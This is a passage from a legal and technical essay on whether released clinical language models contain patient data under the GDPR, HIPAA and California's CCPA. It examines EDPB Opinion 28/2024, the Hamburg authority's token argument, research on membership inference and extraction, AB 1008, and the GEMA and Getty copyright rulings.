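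Her argument is stronger for Article 6 than for Article 9. Recital 50 refers to the "legal basis" for processing, the usual term for the Article 6 grounds, whereas Article 9 bans processing health data unless one of its own exceptions applies. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but can't override them. Until the EDPB finalises the guidelines or a court decides the point, a hospital would be wise to identify an Article 9 exception for the training itself.

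The draft also covers a hospital that gives personal data to another controller for that controller's research. This disclosure is a further use, and it is presumed compatible. But the hospital and the recipient each need an Article 6 basis and, for health data, an Article 9 exception. If a model file contains personal data, the same reasoning should apply when the hospital sends the file instead of the notes.

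The EDPB sets an order of preference for research data. Researchers should use anonymous data if it serves their purpose, pseudonymised data if it doesn't, and directly identifying data only when strictly necessary. The hospital would struggle to justify leaving patients' real names and telephone numbers in version B's training data, because a model can learn to write a discharge note without them. The hospital could therefore have broken the GDPR during training, even if the finished model never reveals a name.

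### The anonymity test in Opinion 28/2024

The GDPR applies to the release only if the file contains personal data. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no and said that authorities must assess each model individually.

Some models can't be anonymous because their purpose is to provide information about people in the training data. The EDPB's example is a speech model tuned on one person's recordings to imitate their voice. A note-writing model has no such purpose, but information from its training data may still remain "absorbed" in its parameters. The EDPB considers the mathematical form of this information irrelevant if someone can extract it by means they are reasonably likely to use.

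Under the Opinion's test, a model is anonymous only if both of the following are "insignificant" for every person whose data went into the training:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model, including by statistical inference
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not

Direct extraction means getting personal data from the model file itself, for instance by analysing its parameters, with little or no use of the ordinary query interface. The test for queries covers both attacks and accidents, such as when a doctor accepts an automatic suggestion and finds another patient's name in it.

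The test applies to every person in the training data, so a model can fail even if its average risk is low. The model would fail if 199,999 of the hospital's notes were beyond recovery but a stranger could readily get it to reproduce the remaining one with the patient's name.

An assessment of whether a model is anonymous must cover every method of identifying someone that the controller, or anybody else, could reasonably be expected to try, which is the standard Recital 26 sets for data generally. The EDPB tells authorities to consider the cost, time and technology involved, the training data and procedure, how the developer releases the model, and what other information could help identify someone. They should also consider people who were never meant to have the model, such as someone who steals the file.

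How a hospital releases the model can therefore change the result of the assessment. A public model is open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods, so authorities may expect it to be tested more than a model that only employees can use. The EDPB adds that the assessment should consider direct access to the model as well as its outputs.

Authorities should also consult the 2014 guidance on anonymisation from the EDPB's predecessor. Under that guidance, data may be anonymous if no one can single out a person in the dataset, link records about the same person, or infer information about a person. If someone can do any of these, the risk needs closer study. The EDPB thinks AI models are very likely to need that study, because people have shown that they can infer information from such models.

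### The evidence authorities should examine

The developer has to support any claim that its model is anonymous. For authorities checking such a claim, the EDPB lists several kinds of evidence, starting with the model's design. They should ask:

- how the developer chose its sources
- whether it removed or pseudonymised personal data before training
- whether it used training methods that discourage memorisation
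- what it did to limit the outputs

The EDPB calls privacy-preserving training methods crucial and gives the example of differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model. Output controls matter less when the developer releases the file, since the EDPB recognises that they may make queries safer without reducing the risk of direct extraction.

Authorities should then check that the developer built the model as planned, using audits and code reviews. They should also examine how often, how thoroughly and how well the developer tested it. The EDPB names several attacks that tests could cover, including membership inference, inferring a person's missing attributes, getting the model to repeat training data, and reconstructing records from the model. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried.

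The last kind of evidence is documentation. Ideally, the hospital would give an authority its impact assessment or its reasons for not doing one, its data protection officer's advice, and the threats it considered. The documents would also show who tested the model, when and how, and what they found. The EDPB specifically mentions the ratio of training data to parameters, which would be a warning sign for a model like the one Ronaghi and colleagues trained.

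No single item on the list is decisive, and the EDPB accepts other methods that protect people equally well. It doesn't say what success rate in an extraction test would still be "insignificant", so two competent authorities could disagree about the same results.

Unlike HIPAA's Safe Harbor, the Opinion gives hospitals a reason to test their models, because a hospital that doesn't test them has little evidence that they are anonymous. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the hospital took effective measures, it may find the hospital in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance under Article 5(2).

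### What the Opinion left out

The EDPB expressly excluded from the Opinion several issues that clinical models raise: special categories of data under Article 9, the compatibility of purposes, impact assessments, data protection by design, and automated decisions about individuals. It noted that all of these may still matter for AI models.

The Opinion's omission of Article 9 affects hospitals most. Much of the Opinion concerns how a developer can rely on legitimate interests under Article 6. A hospital could follow that part and still train its model unlawfully if it had no Article 9 exception. The draft research guidelines fill some of this gap, but they concern research data in general and don't revise the anonymity test for models.

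That test applies to clinical models because the Opinion covers models trained on any personal data. It sets no separate threshold for health data, so a leaked HIV diagnosis counts no more against a claim of anonymity than a leaked shoe size, even though the diagnosis can do much more harm.

### Versions A and B under the test

HIPAA's Safe Harbor list has no special status in the EU. Because the hospital still has the original records, version A's notes are most likely pseudonymised personal data, and the hospital needs grounds under Articles 6 and 9 to train on them. Outsiders may also be able to recognise a patient from a stripped note. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, explain that a combination of attributes can identify a person even when each attribute is common.

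Memorisation therefore matters for version A under the GDPR, even if the notes were stripped of identifiers well enough to satisfy HIPAA. The hospital can't assume that it may post a stripped note, and the same uncertainty applies to releasing a model that repeats one.

Suppose version A reproduces the note about the trapeze artist whose twin had the same rare tumour. Anyone who knows of the twins could recognise the patient, so the model fails the test even if it reveals nothing about anyone else. Reproducing a routine sentence that appears in thousands of notes would not make it fail.

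The case is harder when a stranger could not identify the patient from a passage but the hospital could match it to its records. The Opinion refers to means available to "the controller or another person". Read literally, this wording would make the file personal data for everyone as long as the hospital could make the match. The EU's Court of Justice has since held, in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), that the same information can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another.

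Removing identifiers still strengthens the argument that version A is anonymous. The EDPB lists it among the design measures that count in a developer's favour, and a model can't memorise a name that its training data never contained. If the hospital also used differential privacy and found nothing specific to any patient in its tests, it might have a reasonable case. It would have to test for names that the removal software missed and for unusual stories that identify patients without names.

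Version B is much harder to defend because the hospital trained it on unaltered notes. If a tester can extract a named patient's diagnosis by querying the model, it fails the test for queries. Even if the tester gets nothing, the hospital must still show that other methods are unlikely to succeed for any patient. If the model is available for public download, the hospital can't see what recipients try, so a few failed attacks on a model trained in the ordinary way would be weak evidence. Strong differential privacy could change that assessment, but the hospital would still have difficulty explaining why it used the names at all.

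### If the file is personal data

If the file contains personal data, the hospital needs an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception to release it. Few of these would cover an open download, though patients could give explicit consent to one. National research laws usually require safeguards, which a hospital can't easily maintain once anyone can download the file. Sending the file to a known research institute for a defined project is easier to justify.

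Recipients of a model file that contains personal data need their own legal grounds for processing it. The EDPB's draft research guidelines give the example of a drug company that obtains health data from a university's research database. The university is the controller for running the database and providing the data, and the company is an independent controller for its own research. By the same reasoning, a second hospital that downloads version B and decides to use it on its wards would be a controller for the personal data in the file, including notes about people it has never treated. A cloud company that only hosts the file on the hospital's instructions would be a processor.

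Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest that people who use a released model are typically only recipients unless they process the data further or pass it on. This is reasonable for someone who types a question into a website, but less convincing for an organisation that downloads the weights, because storing personal data already counts as processing under the GDPR. The regulation exempts individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes, so a student experimenting at home might not have to comply, but would lose the exemption by posting an extracted note online.

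Each controller has to tell people what it does with their data, limit the data to what it needs, keep it secure and document its compliance. A recipient should also check whether the developer trained the model lawfully. A hospital that receives model weights can protect the file from theft, but it can't readily tell which patients' data the file contains or delete the parts it doesn't need. Under Article 82, people who suffer damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation.

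Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before a controller processes health data on a large scale, and training on 200,000 notes almost certainly counts. A hospital therefore needs an assessment even if it expects the finished model to be anonymous. In its draft, the EDPB asks researchers to assess the risk that recipients could re-identify someone, the risks of publishing results, and possible harm to relatives. In the trapeze artist's case, those relatives include the twin, whose tumour appears in the same note. If the assessment shows a high risk that the hospital can't reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

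**Transfers.** Chapter V of the GDPR restricts sending personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. The hospital can send the file to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate. Otherwise, it usually needs a safeguard such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, unless a narrow exception applies. The hospital can sign those clauses with a laboratory in Boston, but not with everyone who might download a publicly posted file.

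It is less certain whether an open download is itself a transfer. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under the directive that preceded the GDPR, the Court of Justice held that a person did not transfer personal data abroad by putting it on a web page hosted in the EU. A hospital could find it harder to rely on that judgment if it offers a model file specifically so that researchers worldwide can download it. Even if there is no transfer, the hospital needs legal grounds for publishing the data.

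Patients can ask what data a controller holds about them, have errors corrected, request erasure, and object to processing that rests on certain legal bases. Article 11 relieves a controller of some of these duties if it can show that it can't identify the person in its data. Those duties apply again if the patient supplies information that makes identification possible. For a model, that might be an old discharge note that the hospital can use to test what the model retained.

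The right to erasure has an exception for research, but it applies only when erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. According to the EDPB's draft, this is less likely when a project uses data from many people. Removing one note from a training set of 200,000 would hardly affect the research, so the hospital would struggle to refuse an erasure request on that ground. Removing the note's influence on the finished model could require retraining, and the hospital couldn't change copies that others had already downloaded.

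Patients can object more effectively before training. The draft gives the example of a patient with a rare disease, who may be identifiable even in pseudonymised data. If the trapeze artist objects in time, the hospital can leave out the note. Patients can object only if they know about the project, and the EDPB warns researchers not to imply to people that their data will be anonymous when it will only be pseudonymised. A notice saying that the hospital trains on "anonymised" notes would probably be misleading for version A.

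### The AI Act and pending changes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that depend mainly on how people use an AI system. Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that clinical AI is high-risk when it is a medical device that needs an outside conformity assessment, or a safety component of one. Its provider's duties then include managing risks and documenting the system. The Act does not replace the GDPR, and it sets no threshold for memorisation, reconstruction or membership inference. A model could therefore meet the Act's requirements and still contain personal data.

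The GDPR may soon change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data, add standards for pseudonymisation and simplify the rules on AI training. It must still negotiate with the European Parliament. Keeping the definition would preserve the basis of the EDPB's anonymity test, while the pseudonymisation standards could affect how authorities treat version A's notes. Simpler training rules would not by themselves allow a hospital to publish a model that contains patients' data.

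## The view that a released model is not patient data

Regulators, lawyers and computer scientists have defended, on quite different grounds, something close to the view that a trained model never contained patient data. If that view is right, the hospital could publish version B without first working out what someone might extract from it.

### The Hamburg authority's argument from tokens

The strongest official statement of this view is *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the data protection authority of Hamburg, Germany (HmbBfDI). Its central claim is that "no personal data is stored in LLMs" (large language models).

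HmbBfDI's argument starts with how a language model handles text. Software splits each sentence into tokens and replaces each token with a number. In its example, the name Mia Müller becomes the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to her. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that, in some contexts, "ller" is more likely than "he" to follow "Mü" ("Mü" and "he" form *Mühe*, German for "effort"). HmbBfDI regards this as a pattern of the German language that contains no fact about a woman called Müller.

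HmbBfDI also relies on the legal definition of personal data, which must "relate" to a person. The EU's Court of Justice has applied that definition to IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which all serve to point to a particular person or to something they own. HmbBfDI argues that tokens and the weights connecting them don't serve that purpose. If so, the hospital needn't ask how easily someone could identify a patient from the file, because nothing in it relates to a patient.

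The token argument is flawed because it applies equally well to ordinary text. A computer stores a discharge note as a series of numbers, one or more for each character, and the number for "M" relates to nobody. The note is still personal data, because the characters in that order state facts about a patient. Splitting the note into tokens loses no information, since software can turn the tokens back into the exact note. Any loss must occur during training, and its extent depends on how much the model memorises. If version B completes a patient's name and admission date with her rare diagnosis, its weights encode a fact about her as well as patterns of language.

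HmbBfDI also rejects a comparison with encryption, because the right key restores an encrypted archive completely, while no key can restore a whole training set from a model. That is true, but recovering a single note can still harm a patient. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) answers that the prompt is the key, and that the likelihood of someone using it must be judged for each application.

The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concedes that people have extracted training data, including information about individuals, from fine-tuned models (models trained further on data for a specific task). It doubts that this makes the data "stored" in the legal sense. Output can match a training text by coincidence. Attacks take skill and time, and checking the results requires the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. HmbBfDI cites a study that put the cost of an attack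 at $200, but objects that this figure covers only the queries, not the researchers' expertise or the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. Breaking through a developer's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany, and the Court of Justice disregards illegal means of identification.

These points have some force for a general chatbot trained on much of the web. They are much weaker for version B:

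- The hospital trained it on a narrow set of notes, which resembles the fine-tuning that HmbBfDI concedes can lead to leaks.
- The hospital has the notes, so it can check a match cheaply, and a patient's neighbour may recognise her without them.
- Someone who downloads a public file and prompts it on a laptop doesn't have to break through any safeguard.
- Some leaks involve no attack. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a drafting tool that receives one patient's unusual clotting results and produces what may be an earlier patient's distinctive course of treatment.

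HmbBfDI cites support from the Danish data protection authority, which compared a model to a statistical report that draws on personal data without containing any. The comparison is fair for a model that has learned only general patterns. But another German authority, in Baden-Württemberg, took a different view in October 2024. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the authority noted that numbers used to code data may identify a person, so providers must assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data as output. Two months later, in Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB rejected the blanket claim that models contain no personal data.

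I think the categorical version of the Hamburg argument fails.

A narrower version of this view is correct. A model doesn't contain personal data merely because its developer trained it on some, and output that matches the training text doesn't by itself prove that the model memorised it.

HmbBfDI concludes from its thesis that keeping a language model on a server is not processing under the GDPR. On this view, a patient can't demand correction or erasure of her data in the weights, but she can demand access, correction and erasure for the inputs and outputs of a system that uses the model. If the hospital trained version B unlawfully, the hospital alone would answer for that, and a clinic that received the file could still use it lawfully. HmbBfDI nevertheless tells organisations that run such models to guard against extraction, and those that fine-tune them to have a legal basis for any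 personal data they use.

Attaching rights to outputs works reasonably well when one organisation runs the model and can filter what it produces. After an open release, a patient would have to find every organisation with a copy to exercise those rights. The conclusion about unlawful training depends on the file containing no personal data, and the EDPB accepts it only for models that are in fact anonymous.

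### Domingo-Ferrer on the difficulty of attacks

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, the computer scientist Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues more modestly that releasing a model is less risky than releasing the records. He accepts that models sometimes memorise training data. But anyone can read a released record, whereas learning about the records from a model takes an attack, and he argues that the conditions for a successful attack are rarely met in practice.

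For membership inference, he imagines that Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil's record was in the training data. She can be certain only if the data is exhaustive, meaning it covers the whole population in question. Otherwise the record she has found may belong to someone else with Neil's age, sex and postcode. But if the data covers everyone, she already knows Neil is in it, so she gains something only by learning a further fact, such as his diagnosis. She can learn his diagnosis only if the records that match what she knows about him all show the same or a similar one.

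A follow-up paper adds conditions for the model and the attack. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, require all of the following:

- The model is not badly overfitted: its accuracy on training data exceeds its accuracy on new data by no more than 10 percentage points.
- The model is good enough to use, with accuracy within 5% of the best available.
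- At least 95% of the people the attack flags as members really are members.
- The attack doesn't cost as much as training the model did.

The third condition depends on how common members are among the people the attacker might test. If p is the share of members, TPR the share of members that the attack flags, and FPR the share of non-members that it flags by mistake, then

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

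Suppose an attack flags 7.3% of members and 0.1% of non-members. If half the people tested are members, as researchers often assume, almost 99% of those flagged are members. If the people tested are instead the two million residents of a region, and 200,000 of them are the hospital's patients, only 10% are members and the share falls to 89%.

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 attacks across 61 pairings of attack and dataset. Only 16 of these pairings met the precision condition, and no attack met all four conditions at once.

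Domingo-Ferrer considers two other families of attack. One is property inference, in which an attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as whether most of the images show white men. The attacker learns little about any one person unless the data came from only one or a few people, as when a phone trains a model on its owner's health measurements.

Domingo-Ferrer calls extraction "reconstruction". An attacker could run a membership test on every possible record, but this is feasible only for tables whose columns have few possible values. If it takes 64 bits or more to specify a record, finding it this way is as hard as guessing a 64-bit cryptographic key. Another method reconstructs records from the adjustments made during training, but someone who has only the finished model can't see those adjustments. An attacker without the training data also has no sure way to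 tell a real record from a plausible invented one.

The argument about exhaustive search is the weakest of these when applied to version B, because an attacker doesn't have to search blindly. In Morris and colleagues' terms, what matters is how many bits it takes to specify the note for someone who has the model. For a memorised note that number may be very small, because the model supplies the next words. Domingo-Ferrer treats prompting as guesswork, but he acknowledges that reconstruction from language models has succeeded. He also cites evidence that fine-tuned models are far more vulnerable to membership inference than models with only general training. Jebreel and colleagues leave generative models, including those that write notes, to future work.

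Domingo-Ferrer's membership argument is better, but he demands more certainty than either the GDPR's "reasonably likely" test or HIPAA's "very small" risk standard requires. An employer who is 89% sure that an applicant was in a cancer study could do the applicant real harm, even if the applicant can plausibly deny it. His requirement for exhaustive data also assumes that Alice knows only a few common facts. If she has Neil's CT scan or a full panel of his blood results, hardly anyone else will match. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership reveals the diagnosis when everyone in the training data has the same disease.

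The claim that attacks require too much computation is doubtful for small clinical models. One attack in the review, LiRA, met the precision condition on Texas hospital records, flagging a third of the members and 0.1% of non-members. Jebreel and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding because it requires training 32 to 256 extra models. That would be impractical for a large language model, but a simple risk calculator may take minutes to train.

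A successful membership test on an overfitted laboratory model doesn't prove that a hospital's own model endangers patients. A well-tested predictive model, trained on a large and varied population, may well be much safer to release than the records it was trained on.

### If the notes were de-identified

In the United States, this view starts from HIPAA's exemption for properly de-identified data, which *Feeding the Machine* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, restates. According to this argument, if version A's notes met the de-identification standard, nothing made from them can be PHI. Cook (2023) makes the related point that if the data was de-identified well, even a word-for-word leak should create at most a very small risk of identification.

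This view is largely right for a model trained only on a single set of notes that the hospital was free to publish. The model can't contain more information about the patients than the notes do. Someone who could work out a fact from the model could in principle work it out from the notes, though the model might make the work much easier.

The argument fails when the facts come from separate sources. HHS gives the example of an expert who prepares two versions of the same data, one with detailed locations but ages in five-year bands, and the other with rough locations but ages in days. Each may be safe alone, but the expert must make sure that nobody can merge them to identify a patient. If the hospital trains one model on both versions, and a patient with a very rare tumour appears in each, a prompt about that tumour might make the model output the detailed location from one version and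 the exact age from the other.

Such combinations can greatly increase the risk. According to estimates that HHS cites, year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. A model trained on two de-identified datasets is therefore not necessarily de-identified, and the hospital would need an expert to assess the combination.

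A hospital's model also usually starts from a general-purpose one already trained on public text. If that text included a news story about the trapeze artist and the twin, version A could add the artist's name to details from the stripped note. A review under Expert Determination should find this risk, but Safe Harbor covers it only if the hospital actually knows about it. A release under Safe Harbor could therefore be lawful even though it exposes the patient.

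A detail that a model fills in about a patient isn't always leaked from its training data. Cook describes a model that names a patient John, a name too common to point to a real person. A rarer name would be more suspicious, though the model could have picked that at random too.

The claim that "nothing made from them can be PHI" is also too strong. Under *45 CFR § 164.502* (2019), a covered entity may use or disclose re-identified information only as the Privacy Rule allows. If the hospital's own staff work out whose note version A has reproduced, that note becomes PHI again for the hospital. Expert Determination also depends on who receives the data, so an expert who approved the notes for five named researchers has not approved a public model trained on them.

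Some organisations that share de-identified records don't rely on the argument. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), which cover a widely used collection of de-identified hospital records, tell researchers to treat any model derived from the collection as containing sensitive information and to share it under the same agreement as the records. This is PhysioNet's policy and not an interpretation of HIPAA, but it shows that PhysioNet doesn't consider lawful de-identification of the records enough to justify releasing models without restrictions.

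### The cost of treating every model as a copy of the records

If regulators treated every clinical model as equivalent to its training records, a small hospital with too few patients to train its own model would need legal grounds to receive other hospitals' patient records before it could use their models. Independent researchers would face the same obstacle in checking whether a published model worked on other patients. This would harm patients too, particularly those with rare diseases, whose hospital may see only a handful of similar cases.

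If trained models counted as patient records, some research rules would become very hard to follow. The data policy of the Society for Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance, which runs a registry of heart scans, requires researchers who use the registry's data to publish their trained AI models and code openly (SCMR, 2023). Privacy law could then forbid them to publish those same models.

Protective measures can also make models less accurate. Domingo-Ferrer warns that differential privacy, at settings strong enough to give meaningful protection, can cut accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Jebreel and colleagues argue that even a 1% loss can have serious consequences in healthcare. If a model screens 10,000 people with a disease and its detection rate falls by one percentage point, it misses 100 more of them.

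These burdens are real, but they don't determine what a particular file contains. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch suggests that fear of an effective ban on language models may have inspired the Hamburg theses, and argues that suitable exceptions to data protection duties would be a better solution. That seems right, because legislators can decide that the benefits of sharing a model justify some risk to patients, and attach conditions, without denying the risk.

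The argument is more persuasive against presuming that every model is a copy of its records than against checking each model or limiting who can download it. One clinical model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face is available only to people who accept a health data licence from Stanford and prove that they have completed training in research with human data. Researchers elsewhere can still obtain the weights and test them on their own patients.

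## The view that a model can itself be patient data

The main alternative to the Hamburg authority's position is that a model file is patient data if someone can recover information about the patients from it. Veale and colleagues made the legal case for this view in 2018, and later writers on health data have relied on their argument.

### The argument from pseudonymised data

Suppose an insurer has a list of its customers' names, ages and hospital admission dates, and some of those customers are among the 200,000 patients whose notes were used to train the hospital's model. If the insurer can combine its list with the model to recover their diagnoses, Veale and colleagues call this model inversion. With membership inference, the insurer learns only which customers' notes the hospital used.

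The legal argument is an analogy with pseudonymised data, which remains personal data under the GDPR. The model corresponds to the pseudonymised version of the notes, and the insurer's list corresponds to the key. By this reasoning, an organisation that has both the model and the list, and can make the attack work, holds personal data in each.

After a release, one party usually holds the model and another holds the information needed to identify patients from it. Veale and colleagues cite the *Breyer* judgment, under which data can be personal even if no single party holds everything needed to identify someone. For membership inference, they cite *Nowak*, a 2017 case about exam scripts in which the EU's Court of Justice broadly interpreted "any information" in the definition of personal data. The fact that a patient's note was in the training set can therefore be personal data, even if it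 is trivial.

Veale and colleagues rely only on information that someone can extract from a model. They distinguish this from a much wider argument that could cover any model that affects people. The wider argument resembles one by the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova, who had warned that the Court's broad definition could turn even weather readings into personal data if a city used them to profile residents.

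The weakest step in the argument is the one from one holder to two. *Breyer* counts only means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, so it isn't enough that a suitable list exists somewhere. The Court's 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* also makes it harder to assume that pseudonymised data is personal data for every recipient. The step is easier to defend when anyone can download the model, since the recipients could include a patient's insurer or former husband.

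The analogy is needed more for version A than for version B, because version A's stripped notes identify the trapeze artist only to someone who already knows about the twins. If version B prints a patient's name beside her diagnosis, the output identifies her without a second dataset.

### What would follow for patients and hospitals

If a model is personal data, patients gain rights over it. Veale and colleagues doubt that the right of access would entitle a patient to a copy of the whole model, because that could expose other patients' data. She might learn more from the GDPR's rules on disclosing where data comes from and where it goes. If she asked, the hospital would have to tell her who had received the model, or at least what kinds of organisation had.

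A clinic that downloaded the model would normally have to tell patients where it got their data. It probably has no contact details for them, and the GDPR excuses it if informing them would take disproportionate effort. The clinic must still protect their interests, and the regulation gives publishing the information as an example, so it might have to state on its website that it holds the model and which hospital supplied it. Veale and colleagues think such notices would help outsiders trace how models move between organisations.

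To erase a patient's note, the hospital could retrain the model without it or alter the finished model, though altering a finished model was rarely possible in 2018. Veale and colleagues expected one person's withdrawal to have little effect on a model's general patterns, so they thought the right to erasure would be more useful to groups acting together. A patient whose note the model has memorised has more to gain from acting alone, because she wants the hospital to remove only that passage.

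The right to object is hard to apply to a model, because using one resembles consulting all the records at once, and the hospital can't leave one patient out of a query. If any of the 200,000 patients could object, one objection might stop every ward from using the model. Veale and colleagues consider this reading of the law possible but probably disproportionate. A patient who doesn't want the model used in her own care can already object to the hospital entering her details into it.

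The hospital would also take on duties. It could keep the model only as long as its purpose required. If it shared the file without a legal basis and someone then extracted patient data, the release would probably count as a data breach. Veale and colleagues call this conclusion "relatively shocking", because organisations often share models to avoid sharing records.

They did not recommend basing regulation on their own argument. The argument makes patients' rights depend on a security flaw, so a patient would gain no say over a well-secured model that profiled her unfairly. The flaw is also hard to prove, because a patient or regulator with full access to the model may still lack the second dataset needed for the attack. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB partly addresses that problem by expecting the developer to support any claim that its model is anonymous.

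### Models leaving UK secure research environments

The UK kept the GDPR's rules in domestic law after leaving the EU. Kerasidou and colleagues apply the argument to models that researchers train in the UK's secure research environments and then want to export. They accept that a model may itself be a personal dataset if it discloses training data, but call the classification "debatable".

Kerasidou and colleagues are more concerned with who is responsible after a model file is exported. If the model is personal data, someone has to specify the risks and controls before export. When they wrote in 2023, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office had not said what those controls should be or who should specify them. The hospital and the researcher could settle responsibility by contract, though Kerasidou and colleagues wanted national guidance. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues suggest that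 for riskier models the contract should either transfer the original controller's duties to the recipient or state that the original controller keeps them.

Kerasidou and colleagues also point out that a model file that identifies nobody when a hospital releases it may identify someone later, when combined with new data. They therefore propose further ethical checks during and after a project, with a new assessment if the risk changes. A hospital could arrange this with one partner that uses its model under contract, but not for every copy of a file on a public website.

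### California's AB 1008

In the United States, HHS came close to this view when it described ePHI in prediction models as protected. California went further and wrote a version of the view into the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which gives residents rights over personal information that businesses hold.

Under an amending bill, AB 1008, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the privacy group EPIC.

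An earlier draft of California's AB 1008 referred to the "model weights of artificial neural networks". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), reports that the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared language models to .zip files. She argued that a business could use a model to compress personal information and send it to a buyer, and that the CCPA should apply to that transfer as it would to a compressed spreadsheet. Industry groups replied that weights are mathematical values and contain no personal data. Bauer-Kahan then agreed to replace the reference to weights with the wording about systems.

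The new wording focuses on a model's output rather than its file. Francis, Do and Gray note in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that a "system" may include the interface and filters around a model. They also cite a legislative analysis suggesting that a business could meet a deletion request by blocking the relevant outputs. If so, the law may not treat the weights as personal information.

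The filter would suit a company that runs its model on its own servers, but it would help little after an open release, because recipients can remove it. Francis and colleagues add that if the information is in the model itself, anyone who buys or licenses the model would take on the same duties as someone who buys a database of personal information.

Staff at California's privacy agency thought the bill restated existing law. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) wrote that personal information in an AI system was already subject to consumers' rights of access, correction and deletion. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) called the reference to AI systems "inaccurate and misleading" and complained that the bill didn't define them.

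The wording is loose, since any language model can output something true about a real person by chance. To be workable, the phrase has to mean only information that the system has retained about a person.

AB 1008 matters less to hospitals than its wording suggests. Under section 1798.146 of California's Civil Code, the CCPA exempts PHI that a covered entity or business associate collects under HIPAA (FindLaw, 2025). The section also exempts medical information covered by California's confidentiality law, patient data that meets HIPAA's de-identification standard, and information used in research that follows the applicable privacy and ethics rules. The CCPA would therefore not ordinarily apply to version B while the hospital held it, or to version A if its notes were properly de-identified. HIPAA would still determine whether the hospital could publish either file.

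De-identified data loses its exemption if someone re-identifies it. A company that used version A to work out the trapeze artist's diagnosis could then have duties under the CCPA. It might also violate section 1798.148, which bans re-identifying such data except for listed purposes, such as treatment by a covered entity (reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code*, 2023).

The law is less clear for a software company that downloads version B. HIPAA doesn't apply to the company, and the exemption doesn't specify whether information still counts as PHI after it has left the hospital.

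### Copyright as a test of "contained in the weights"

Two copyright rulings from November 2025 address a similar question, whether a model contains the works that trained it. They appear to conflict.

GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", which OpenAI had used to train its models. When GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, it reproduced much of the text without searching the web.

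The Regional Court of Munich I ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to the headnotes in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the output from a simple prompt. Memorised lyrics are a copy under German law because they have a physical form in the model and people can make them perceptible again. This applies even if the lyrics are broken up across the parameters rather than stored in a separate block of data.

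OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the appeal was still undecided on 31 July 2026, when the lower court ruled largely for GEMA in a separate case against the music generator Suno. The Suno ruling wasn't final either.

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the English High Court decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, argued that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by making its image generator, Stable Diffusion, available there. The court accepted that an intangible file could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over watermarks in some generated images. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright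 questions*, Getty was due to argue its copyright case before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty argued that training the model would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done it in the UK, and that this was enough. It did not claim that the weights contained copies of its pictures. GEMA presented outputs that matched the lyrics. Dar and colleagues found near-copies of patients' scans in the output of their image generator, and a hospital whose testers found the same couldn't rely on the *Getty* ruling.

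Commentators disagree about the Munich court's reasoning. The blog TechnoLlama accepts it, arguing that copyright law has long covered compressed files and that weights are no different in principle from bits on a hard drive. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope.

The ruling weakens the argument that a model can't contain a text because training turns the text into numbers. The judgment also records that researchers can use a model's probabilities to tell whether an output is memorised, even without the training data. This is relevant to Domingo-Ferrer's claim that an attacker can't reliably distinguish a real record from an invented one.

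Copyright law doesn't settle the privacy question, because it protects wording, while privacy law protects information about people. A model that paraphrases a note may reveal that a named patient has HIV without copying any of the doctor's sentences. Membership inference, which tests whether a patient's record was in the training data, reproduces no text. A model could also infringe copyright by repeating a leaflet on wound care word for word, yet reveal nothing about a patient.

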